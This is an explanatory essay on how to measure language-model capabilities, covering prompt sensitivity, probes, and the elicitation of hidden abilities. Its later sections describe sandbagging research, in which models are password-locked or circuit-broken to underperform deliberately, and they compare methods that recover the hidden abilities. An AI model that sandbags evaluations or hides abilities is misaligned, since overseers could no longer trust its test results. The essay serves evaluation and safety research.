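Even trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a question and its answer. LLaMA-2-13B's scores on the same task differed by as much as 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats.

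Later work has attributed much of this sensitivity to the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Andong Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Scores varied much less across templates when another language model judged the answers than when a program looked for an exact match or compared the probabilities of the options. Exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, and some prompts may lead to such wording more often than others.

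Kirouane and Petrocheilos found similar faults in their own scoring. They had asked models to end with a line such as "The answer is B", but their program took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong, the program took its answer from the explanation. In one test, this error gave the trained model a false advantage of 29.8 points. The program also misread numbers written in Greek style, where 17.500 means 17,500.

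Missing answer lines also had a large effect on scores. On mathematics, one trained model scored 83.3 per cent and the original model scored 92.9. Among responses that included the requested line, the scores were 95.8 and 96.0. The trained model may still be worse at mathematics, because a model may be more likely to leave out the line on questions it can't solve. Dropping those responses would then remove many of its hardest questions. A better check would be to have someone read the responses without the line and count how many contain a right answer.

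Format still matters when a model's answer goes straight into another program, because the wrong format can then be as bad as the wrong answer. Wang and Bagci's damaged models, which often gave the right answer in a broken template, would have been useless for that purpose. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do arithmetic should not count a missing bracket as a mistake in arithmetic.

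### When a new format lowers the score

Researchers also reformat problems that a model already solves, to see whether its success depends on familiar details. Lewis and Mitchell did this by reordering the alphabet in letter analogies. They also replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &, as Mitchell explains in the essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. People, unlike the GPT models, solved the altered problems about as well as the originals.

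The models succeeded with the ordinary alphabet but failed with altered ones, which suggests that their method depended on the ordinary alphabet. For example, a model might have seen "abc" followed by "abd" so often that it hardly needed to work out the relation. But an altered alphabet can also add a demand, and Taylor Webb and colleagues attributed the failures to counting. The human results are evidence against the altered problems being much harder for everyone, but the extra demand could still be larger for a model, since people and models can find different things difficult.

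Beger and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test on GPT-5.2. They replaced the usual digits in grid puzzles with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0, without changing the puzzles' logic. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79 to 65 per cent on one set and from 23 to 15 per cent on a harder one. They suggest that training on such puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the digits. It may also have relied on the order of the digits, as Gemini did when it sorted shapes by the number assigned to their colour.

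The symbols may also have been harder to read. Researchers could check by asking the model to translate each symbol grid back into digits before solving the puzzle. If it made mistakes in the translation, difficulty reading the symbols would explain at least part of the drop. If it translated every grid correctly and then scored as well as it did on the originals, it was already able to do every step needed to solve the symbol version, but did not combine them without the instruction to translate first.

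## Is the capability absent or only inaccessible?

If a model fails a problem in every format researchers try, the model may lack the ability to solve it, or the researchers may not have found the conditions under which it can. Neuropsychologists face a similar question with patients who no longer understand certain words. A patient who cannot say what a trowel is may have lost the meaning of the word (a storage deficit), or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it (an access deficit).

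In 1979 Warrington and Shallice, who had tested K.F. ten years earlier, proposed ways to tell these deficits apart. Warrington later developed them with Rosaleen McCarthy. Four of the criteria are:

| Criterion | If the knowledge is lost | If access is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The patient fails the same words every time | The patient fails different words on different occasions |
| Cueing | Hints do not help | Hints often help |
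| Word frequency | Rare words suffer much more than common ones | Frequency makes little difference |
| Response rate | Longer pauses between words do not help | Longer pauses help |

The reasoning is that a lost meaning stays lost, even on another day or with a hint, and that people store common words more securely. If the meaning is intact but hard to access, the patient may retrieve it at some times and not at others, or need time to recover after each retrieval. Suppose a patient gets 50 of 100 words right in each of two sessions. If the other words are lost, the same 50 will be right both times. If access fails at random, only about 25 will be right both times.

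Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 1993 that such criteria mean little without a theory of how the mind stores and accesses meanings. They thought the distinction was potentially useful but the evidence for it was far from compelling. Suppose a word's meaning consists of ten features, and a patient needs seven of them to define the word. Damage has destroyed four, leaving six, but on some days a neighbouring word happens to activate a seventh. The patient will succeed on those days, and a hint that supplies a missing feature will also help. Both results point to an access deficit, even though part of the meaning has been lost.

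### The criteria applied to language models

A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer every time, so testing consistency requires sampling answers at random. Suppose two models are each right in 30 per cent of attempts. One always answers the same 30 questions out of 100 correctly, while the other has a 30 per cent chance on every question. Asking each question once cannot distinguish them. If researchers ask each question 16 times, the first model still gets only 30 right, but the second gets nearly all of them right at least once, because its chance of doing so on any given question is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 0.997.

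One success in many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge, because repeated guesses can produce the right answer by chance. A model that picks at random from 20 plausible cities has a 56 per cent chance of naming the right one at least once in 16 attempts. A right answer that came up much more often than comparable wrong ones would be stronger evidence.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, cued 16 models by giving them the first token of the right answer to factual questions and letting them continue. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made the models less accurate, so the improvement did not come merely from having an answer started for them.

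The two criteria partly agree. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times without a cue, it was right at least once for 77 per cent of the errors the cue had corrected. It did so for 59 per cent of all its errors, which implies roughly 43 per cent of those the cue had not corrected.

But a cue also supplies information. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared cueing a model with the right first token and cueing it with a wrong one of the same type, such as the start of another city's name, to which the model had assigned about the same probability. They used questions where the right token was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued more confidently from the right token than from the wrong one in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50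 per cent expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the cue sometimes does more than narrow the options, but this extra effect probably doesn't account for most of the corrected errors. If a model always preferred the right start when it had relevant information and otherwise had no preference, these figures would mean it had information about 20 to 33 per cent of the questions. The models also could not make much use of this information. One model gained little from searching through 36 possible first characters, because it usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

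The frequency criterion gives a less clear result. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the article up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the article. Two of the questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played.

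GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they did not know 26 to 34 per cent. In Gemini 3 Pro, popularity mattered much more for recall than for encoding:

| Facts from | Encoded | Recalled, if encoded |
|---|---|---|
| The most visited fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| The least visited fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

A clinician using the 1979 criteria would take a strong frequency effect as a sign of lost knowledge. Here it seems to be mainly a sign of poor access, the kind of ambiguity Rapp and Caramazza had in mind.

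However, the scoring exaggerates the gap between encoding and recall. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. If a model had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each test, 96 per cent of facts would count as encoded and only 41 per cent as known. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. The scoring also cannot explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9 per cent of encoded facts even when the questions were not reversed.

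Response rate has no close counterpart in AI models. A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, and each new conversation starts afresh, so a pause should make no difference. Researchers can instead give a model more computation by letting it reason before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to do this, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of facts that were not encoded. They infer that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. This is plausible, but a model that has stored one fact about a subject has probably stored others, and it could be working out the answer from those.

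### Recognising faces without knowing it

Some people who can no longer recognise faces after brain damage, a condition called prosopagnosia, still respond differently to familiar ones. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2023) reviews the evidence. Patients' skin conductance, which depends on sweating, differed between familiar and unfamiliar faces. Patients learned to pair faces with their true names faster than with false ones. Seeing a famous face also affected how quickly patients classified a printed name as a politician's or a pop star's. Psychologists call this covert recognition because the patients did not feel that they recognised the faces.

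One explanation was that these patients had an intact system for recognising faces that had become disconnected from awareness. Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, proposed instead that the system was damaged but not destroyed. They built a simple network that recognised faces, then damaged the part that handled vision. The damaged network showed covert recognition in three quite different tasks, although it had no separate system for this.

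For example, suppose a network identifies a person when the signal for that person reaches 10. A face normally supplies 12, but after damage it supplies only 6, so the network cannot name the face. If the person's printed name then adds one unit per step, the network identifies the person in four steps, compared with ten if it had not seen the face. Relearning is faster for a similar reason. The surviving weights already produce part of the signal for the right name, so training has less to change.

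Failing the direct test and passing the indirect ones is therefore only a single dissociation, which one weakened system can produce.

Burton, Young and colleagues also reproduced the pattern in *Understanding covert recognition*, by changing one set of connections in a different model. Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Perspectives on Prosopagnosia and models of face recognition*, associate this account with damage to the links between intact records of faces and the units that stand for people. Such damage is closer to an access deficit, while damage to the visual system is closer to a storage deficit. Covert recognition is compatible with either, so it cannot show which one a patient has.

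Young and Burton (1999), in *Simulating face recognition*, objected that Farah's network could simulate only the results it was built to explain, whereas their own could usually simulate new ones too. Stone and Valentine found a possible problem for both networks. When ten severely impaired patients had to pick the familiar face from a pair, nine scored above 50 per cent, and neither network clearly reproduced this. But the average was only 55.5 per cent, which was barely statistically significant.

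Patients with prosopagnosia can also briefly recognise faces with the right help. A patient called P.V. could not name any of eight faces until researchers told her that all eight people had the same profession. She then said they were politicians and named seven of them, the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. When she later saw the same faces one at a time, she recognised none.

Pitcher and colleagues tried a different kind of help with a patient called Herschel. In one session he failed to recognise King Charles or Paul McCartney from any single photo, but he identified both men when he saw six photos of each together. His successes varied between sessions. By the 1979 criteria, this inconsistency and the benefit of cues suggest an access deficit. But a damaged system could behave the same way if several weak signals together were enough for recognition. Pitcher and colleagues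 say such cases severely challenged the idea of an intact but disconnected system.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not write

Researchers can test language models indirectly as well. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions each, on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. They then scored the answers in several ways and measured knowledge like this:

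knowledge = pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Two of the scores came from the model's output. They were the probability that it would write the answer and the probability that it would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. A third score came from a probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the model's activations after it read a question and an answer. The researchers said that a model had hidden knowledge if the probe ranked answers better than every score based on the model's output.

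One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The scores from Gemma 2 9B were:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
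| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked every pair correctly, but it gave even the best answer a probability below one half. If each answer had been classified separately, with one half as the cutoff, all of them would have been rejected.

On average, the probe's knowledge score was 40 per cent higher than the best score from the model's output. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, which was relatively good at judging answers when asked. For 9 per cent of questions, the model never gave a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. A researcher who used only the consistency criterion would have concluded that these facts were lost.

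This is stronger evidence of recognition than of recall, because the probe works only after someone has supplied the answer. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the right answer had always been among the candidates, so for many questions the probe could have recognised the right answer but the model never produced it.

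The answers the researchers added may also have been easier to pick out. The right answer to a question about a book is a real author, while some of the model's wrong answers may have been garbled or invented names. A probe that could tell real authors from invented ones would rank the right answer highly without any information about who wrote the book. Researchers could test this by also adding an answer that is correct for a different question, much as Sok and colleagues did with their cues.

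The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the output-based scores involved no training. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may express some apparently hidden knowledge in the right context. A fact is therefore hidden only with respect to the ways researchers have asked for it.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

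*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gap between probes and answers. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Some pairs tested form, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter", and others tested meaning, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks. On syntax, probes averaged 97 per cent across six versions of three models, but the models averaged only 56.1 per cent when asked which sentence was better. Both methods gave higher scores for form than for meaning.

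He et al. treat the answers as performance and the probe scores as competence. The low score for answers probably underestimates the models' competence, since choosing between "1" and "2" is an auxiliary demand. In the same study, training the models to follow instructions improved their answers about form but hardly changed the probe scores. But the probe scores are not a true measure of competence either, because a probe can read information that the model does not use.

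In the number-copying network from Makelov and colleagues, for example, a probe could read the number perfectly from the first unit, although that unit has no connection to the output. Similarly, a language model's activity contains much information about the words it has just processed, but only some of that information affects the next token.

A probe may also learn part of the capability itself. If the model's activity records that a sentence contains "mice" and "was", a flexible enough probe can learn from labelled examples that the two do not go together. The experiment would then show that the probe can learn grammar. Researchers reduce this risk by using simple probes and testing them on new material, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

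Another control is to see how well a probe does without meaningful information. He and colleagues gave each sentence a fixed list of random numbers, trained a probe on those, and used the result to adjust the real score:

adjusted score = probe score × (1 + (0.5 − score with random numbers) ÷ 0.5)

If the probe scores 0.9 on the model's activity and 0.6 on random numbers, the adjusted score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The adjustment penalises a probe that can succeed without any information about the sentences. It does not test whether the probe is learning grammar from the words, because random numbers contain no words. An untrained model would be a better comparison for that, because its activity depends on the words even though it has learned nothing about them.

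None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. Researchers have to change the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) builds this into its account of competence, in which the relevant properties must cause the performance and irrelevant ones must not affect it. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from the activity of the model BERT and found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model's predictions depended on it.

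Removing information is less useful for testing hidden knowledge. If a model never writes the right answer, deleting what it has stored about that answer may have no visible effect, whether the information was irrelevant or too weak to matter. Researchers would learn more by strengthening the signal that the probe reads and checking whether the model starts to write right answers to new questions. They would also need to strengthen the signals for plausible wrong answers, because if the model then wrote those just as often, the intervention would be supplying the answer instead of uncovering it.

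## What eliciting a capability shows

Strengthening a signal inside a model is one way to elicit a capability, which means finding conditions under which the model shows it. Researchers can also reword a question, add examples, give the model longer to reason, let it use tools, or train it further. If the model then succeeds, it may already have had the ability, or the researchers may have taught it. Similarly, an actor who remembers a speech after hearing its first line already knew it, but one who needs an afternoon of coaching may have just learned it.

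### What it means to have a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give such answers. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively provide the capability. If the task is to translate French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not.

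Even reliable success can be a coincidence. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" will correctly answer 23 + 34 without adding the numbers. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

A model is "trying" to add, in the sense used here, if addition is the best explanation of its answer. It does not need to have an intention. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking this by changing the question. If "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is 24 + 34?", the answer should change, but if it is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", the answer should stay the same. The model that always outputs 57 fails the first check.

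Their definition gives different verdicts on three models that all fail when someone simply asks them to add:

- A base model has had no training beyond next-token prediction. Asked "What is 23 + 34?", it may continue with more questions, as if the text were a worksheet. That is not an attempt at addition, so it does not count as a failure. If the model correctly completes "23 + 34 =" and similar sums, it can add.
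- Another model adds correctly once its prompt includes one solved sum. It can add too. Harding and Sharadin think that examples in a prompt help a model to try the right task, and nobody could learn addition from "12 + 13 = 25" alone.
- A third model adds only after training on a thousand sums. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its design and weights, so training produces a new model. The new model can add, but it is a further question whether the old one could. They accept that very cheap training would be indirect evidence that it could.

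The definition gives awkward results in some cases. If a model attempts only five of 100 questions and gets all five right, it has succeeded whenever it tried, but it may have tried only the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin recommend caution in such cases. They also consider a model whose developers have trained it so thoroughly that nothing could make it write hate speech. It would presumably succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can. They could avoid this result by also requiring that the model has a realistic probability of doing something that would lead to success.

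*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a different definition, under which a model can add if it contains a circuit that can add, even if that circuit is never active. Du and colleagues' addition model worked out the right sums but gave memorised wrong answers, so by this definition it could add those numbers. But the definition also covers abilities that nobody could ever elicit, so even repeated failure to elicit an ability would be little evidence that the model lacks it.

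### Finding an ability or supplying one

The methods below are roughly in order of how much they add to the model:

| Method | What success usually reveals | When it supplies the ability instead |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | The model had misread the task or not attempted it | The new wording contains the answer or the method |
| Examples in the prompt | The model had not identified the task | The examples contain facts or rules that the model lacked |
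| More reasoning time | The model can reach the answer with more computation | The extra steps include help from outside the model |
| Tools | The model can use the tool for this purpose | The tool does the work that the test is meant to measure |
| Fine-tuning | The original model had most of what it needed, if a little training is enough | The training data contain enough information to teach the task |

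The order is only approximate, because a prompt can contain a textbook and a training run may use one example. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training. This rule would classify an ability that needs one training example as absent, and an ability that needs a textbook in the prompt as latent.

Giving a model more time to reason does not change its weights, so the ability belongs to the same model. Harding and Sharadin point out that examples make a model more likely to try, whereas written reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Success with reasoning does not show that the model could succeed without it, which may matter if the model will have to answer immediately.

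When a model uses tools, the ability may belong only to the model and tools together. For example, o3 did much better with pictures of grids when it used Python to read them than when it worked alone. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating sufficiently complex additions of this kind as part of a new model.

### How much did the training add?

A model that has an ability but does not show it can get the same score as a model that lacks the ability, and both can improve with training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to distinguish them by how much information the training supplies. They measure a model's error on a question in bits. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave a quarter costs 2 bits. Then:

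excess description length = total cost of the training answers − number of answers × average cost of a new answer after training

The model's loss on each training answer is measured just before the model learns from it. Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both reach 0.2 bits by the end of 1,000 examples. The first reached 0.2 bits after five examples, so its excess, the total loss above 0.2 bits per answer, is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improved steadily, so its excess is about 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits. The two models would have identical scores on tests before and after training, but the second had to absorb a hundred times as much information.

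*Bits That Count*, a companion study of real models, found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, one example was enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited how many weights could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. At 16 bits each, a hundred weights can store only 200 characters of plain text. That is very little room for a new skill, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

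Improvement after a small amount of training does not prove that a model already had the capability, because some things are quick to learn. A model might learn from one example to give distances in miles instead of kilometres, and every answer would then improve. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove much of the uncertainty about a simple rule. They also distinguish learning the answer format, which produces an early improvement, from gaining the ability itself.

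A comparison model helps with this problem. Suppose ten examples raise a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent, while the same examples raise the score of a model known to lack the ability from 20 to 35. Learning the format could explain about 15 points of the first model's improvement, but probably not the other 45. The comparison is fair only if the second model isn't a slower learner in general, so researchers should check that both learn some unrelated task equally fast. Controlled experiments in *Bits That Count* support the claim that the difference between eliciting and teaching comes from whether the model already has relevant knowledge.

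Researchers can also test the model on tasks it was not trained on. If training on algebra greatly improves its performance on geometry, the algebra examples are unlikely to have taught it the geometry. They might still have taught it an answer format that both subjects use, so this check works best alongside a comparison model.

### Abilities that researchers hid themselves

These arguments would be easier to assess if we knew in advance what a model could do. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues created suitable test cases by training models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They did this partly because a model might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In one experiment, a programming model with 7 billion weights wrote good code when given the password and otherwise imitated the poor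 code of a model with 1 billion weights. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

Training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. On a task of explaining mistakes in code, the models never reached the level they achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to write their best explanations through rewards and could not closely imitate the demonstrations.

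Even imperfect demonstrations could unlock some of the hidden ability. After training on answers from the weaker model Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself. They could hardly have learned the extra ability from Llama 7B, which lacked it. But they often did much worse than with the password, so anyone who relied on those demonstrations would have underestimated the models.

Training also transferred between subjects. Demonstrations in one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and this generally worked even when each area had its own password. Transfer between multiple-choice subjects was less consistent. Training on a subject that the researchers had left out of the locking was not very effective, although the lock had spread to such subjects, so the model underperformed on them too.

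Without demonstrations, the researchers could instead reward the locked model for right answers. This often worked, but only if the model sometimes got a question right. In mathematics, when it imitated the weakest model, it produced few good solutions to reward.

### Later recovery rates and failures

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They concluded that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, re-examined the verdict on steering. They measured success like this:

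share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 10 per cent when locked, 90 per cent with the password and 70 per cent after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered 60 of the 80 percentage points lost to locking, or 75 per cent. In eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuning recovered between 90 and 103 per cent on average. The share can exceed 100 per cent because a fine-tuned model may do better than the locked model does with its password. Adding random noise to the weights recovered almost nothing.

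Le and colleagues' own method recovered 94 to 101 per cent without training. They found a direction in the model's activity that distinguished answers with the password from answers without it, then set the model's value along that direction to the level it usually has when the password is present. In one model, the value was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value was about three-fifths of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, then rose sharply. Earlier attempts at steering may have failed because they added a fixed amount that did not take the value past this point.

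A direction found with school science questions also recovered withheld answers about hazardous biology. But a direction found in models prompted to answer wrongly recovered nothing in models trained to answer wrongly. The directions therefore seem to reflect how an ability was hidden rather than the ability itself. The method also relies on observing the unlocked model. When Le and colleagues didn't use the password at all, they recovered only about 28 per cent.

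Both methods failed on a harder lock called circuit-breaking, which adds training that disrupts the model's activity whenever the password is missing. With the password, the model was within four percentage points of its original accuracy, so the ability was clearly still there. Yet fine-tuning, a standard method for finding such abilities, recovered at most 19 per cent.

The result also depended on the scoring. Le and colleagues tested their method on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The method seemed to recover 89 per cent when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but it recovered 35 per cent when they required coherent text.

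Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, found that fine-tuning could also fail on ordinary password locks. They used the models from *The Elicitation Game*, two with each kind of lock, and report accuracy rather than the share recovered:

| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning all weights | Fine-tuning a small added set |
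|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock, base | 58% | 28% | 39% |
| Password lock, instruction-trained | 51% | 18% | 21% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 27% | 58% | 55% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28% | 29% | 34% |

Someone who used only fine-tuning would have greatly underestimated the models with ordinary locks, and someone who used only examples would have greatly underestimated the first circuit-broken model. Results also varied widely between runs, and the 28 per cent for the first circuit-broken model is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 17 points. Le and colleagues' high recovery rates for fine-tuning come from other locked models, and the two groups may also have trained their models differently, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that one failed training run is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

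### Why a trained lock may be easy to undo

A lock that researchers add at the end of training may be superficial, leaving the underlying ability intact. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task before the lock, while others learned both together. Unlocking the second group to the same extent took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small.

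The locks are also cruder than real passwords. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes giving locked models a stored version of a password. A wrong password in the same format worked as well as the right one, and part of the right password recovered part of the ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier work which found that training on harmless, unrelated data erases most behaviours that researchers deliberately add to models in this way.

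Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in other ways from models whose abilities are hidden naturally. They had recently trained their models to do the tasks well, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to bring back. A natural failure may have no single trigger, such as a password, that would reverse it. For example, a model that has stored a fact may be unable to recall it because the relevant signal is too weak. Le and colleagues found something similar in models that learned through rewards to hide an ability while writing longer answers. The change was spread over many tokens, and in three of four usable training runs their method could not recover the ability without damaging the text.

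High recovery rates on password-locked models are good evidence that a method can remove a simple lock, but much weaker evidence that it would find every ability a model has.

### Lower and upper bounds

A genuine success sets a lower bound on capability, because the model can do at least that well under those conditions. The bound applies to the system that succeeded, which may be a model with tools or a newly trained version. A failure sets no upper bound unless researchers can also argue that they tried hard enough to elicit the capability.

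Repeating the same test helps only a little. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, the probability that it fails K times in a row is (1 − p) to the power K. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ K

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, we can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3 per cent. This limit applies only to the same prompt and settings, and the model might do much better with a different prompt. Even a 3 per cent success rate can matter, because someone who makes 100 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes problems a model practically never solves from those it solves reliably, with many in between. A hundred failures rule out reliable success under the tested conditions, but they don't show whether the model would succeed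 rarely or never.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes what is needed to argue that testers have tried hard enough to elicit a capability. If the concern is misuse, the testers should have at least as much skill and labour as the people who might misuse the model. A hundred full-time contractors might outdo a few individuals acting alone, but not everyone who experiments with an openly released model. The testers also have to repeat the work, because better methods may appear later.

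If researchers worry that something in the model keeps its score down, they have to argue that the same thing happens during training, that training rewards better answers, and that it removes the problem. The last step can fail. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, rewarding right answers did little when the model hardly ever found one.

Some researchers hope to get closer to an upper bound on a model's abilities by editing its weights or activity, since this can recover abilities that no ordinary prompt would. A high score obtained this way is more informative about the worst case. But the circuit-broken models show that a model may still be capable of more than a low score suggests.

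### Does success show a cognitive ability?

Some critics object to inferring cognitive abilities from test scores at all. People readily see minds in machines, and even ELIZA, a simple chatbot, fooled some of its users in the 1960s. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because nothing connects its words to the world. Gary Marcus cites a program that learned to play the video game Breakout. Observers said it had realised that tunnelling through a wall was the best strategy, but small changes to such games showed that programs of this kind had learned only superficial responses.

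Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, summarises their position in the rule that behaviour is not evidence of a general cognitive ability unless theory gives a reason to think the system could have it, such as a connection between words and the world. Rushing argues that under this rule, failing a test would absurdly count as evidence that the system has the required feature.

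Suppose, for example, that understanding requires a certain feature, and we think a model has a 50 per cent chance of having it. If the model has the feature, we think there is a 40 per cent chance that it understands, so the overall chance of understanding is 20 per cent. The model then passes a test, and we raise the chance that it understands, if it has the feature, to 80 per cent. But under the rule, passing is no evidence of understanding, so the overall chance must stay at 20 per cent. This is possible only if the chance that the model has the feature falls from 50 to 25 per cent, which means that passing the test counts as evidence against the feature and failing it would count as evidence for it.

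This is a good objection to the rule for anyone unsure whether models have the feature. Someone certain that they lack it can consistently ignore every test result, but then has to defend that certainty on other grounds. Marcus's example supports the more modest conclusion that researchers should change the task and see whether the model still succeeds. Harding and Sharadin recommend much the same check.

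They also accept that no behavioural test can separate two abilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Real understanding and a very thorough sensitivity to word patterns might be such a pair. Elicitation can therefore show that a model translates French reliably, which is often what we need to know, without showing that it understands French. Evidence from inside the model might help determine whether it does, but only if people first agree on what understanding would look like there.
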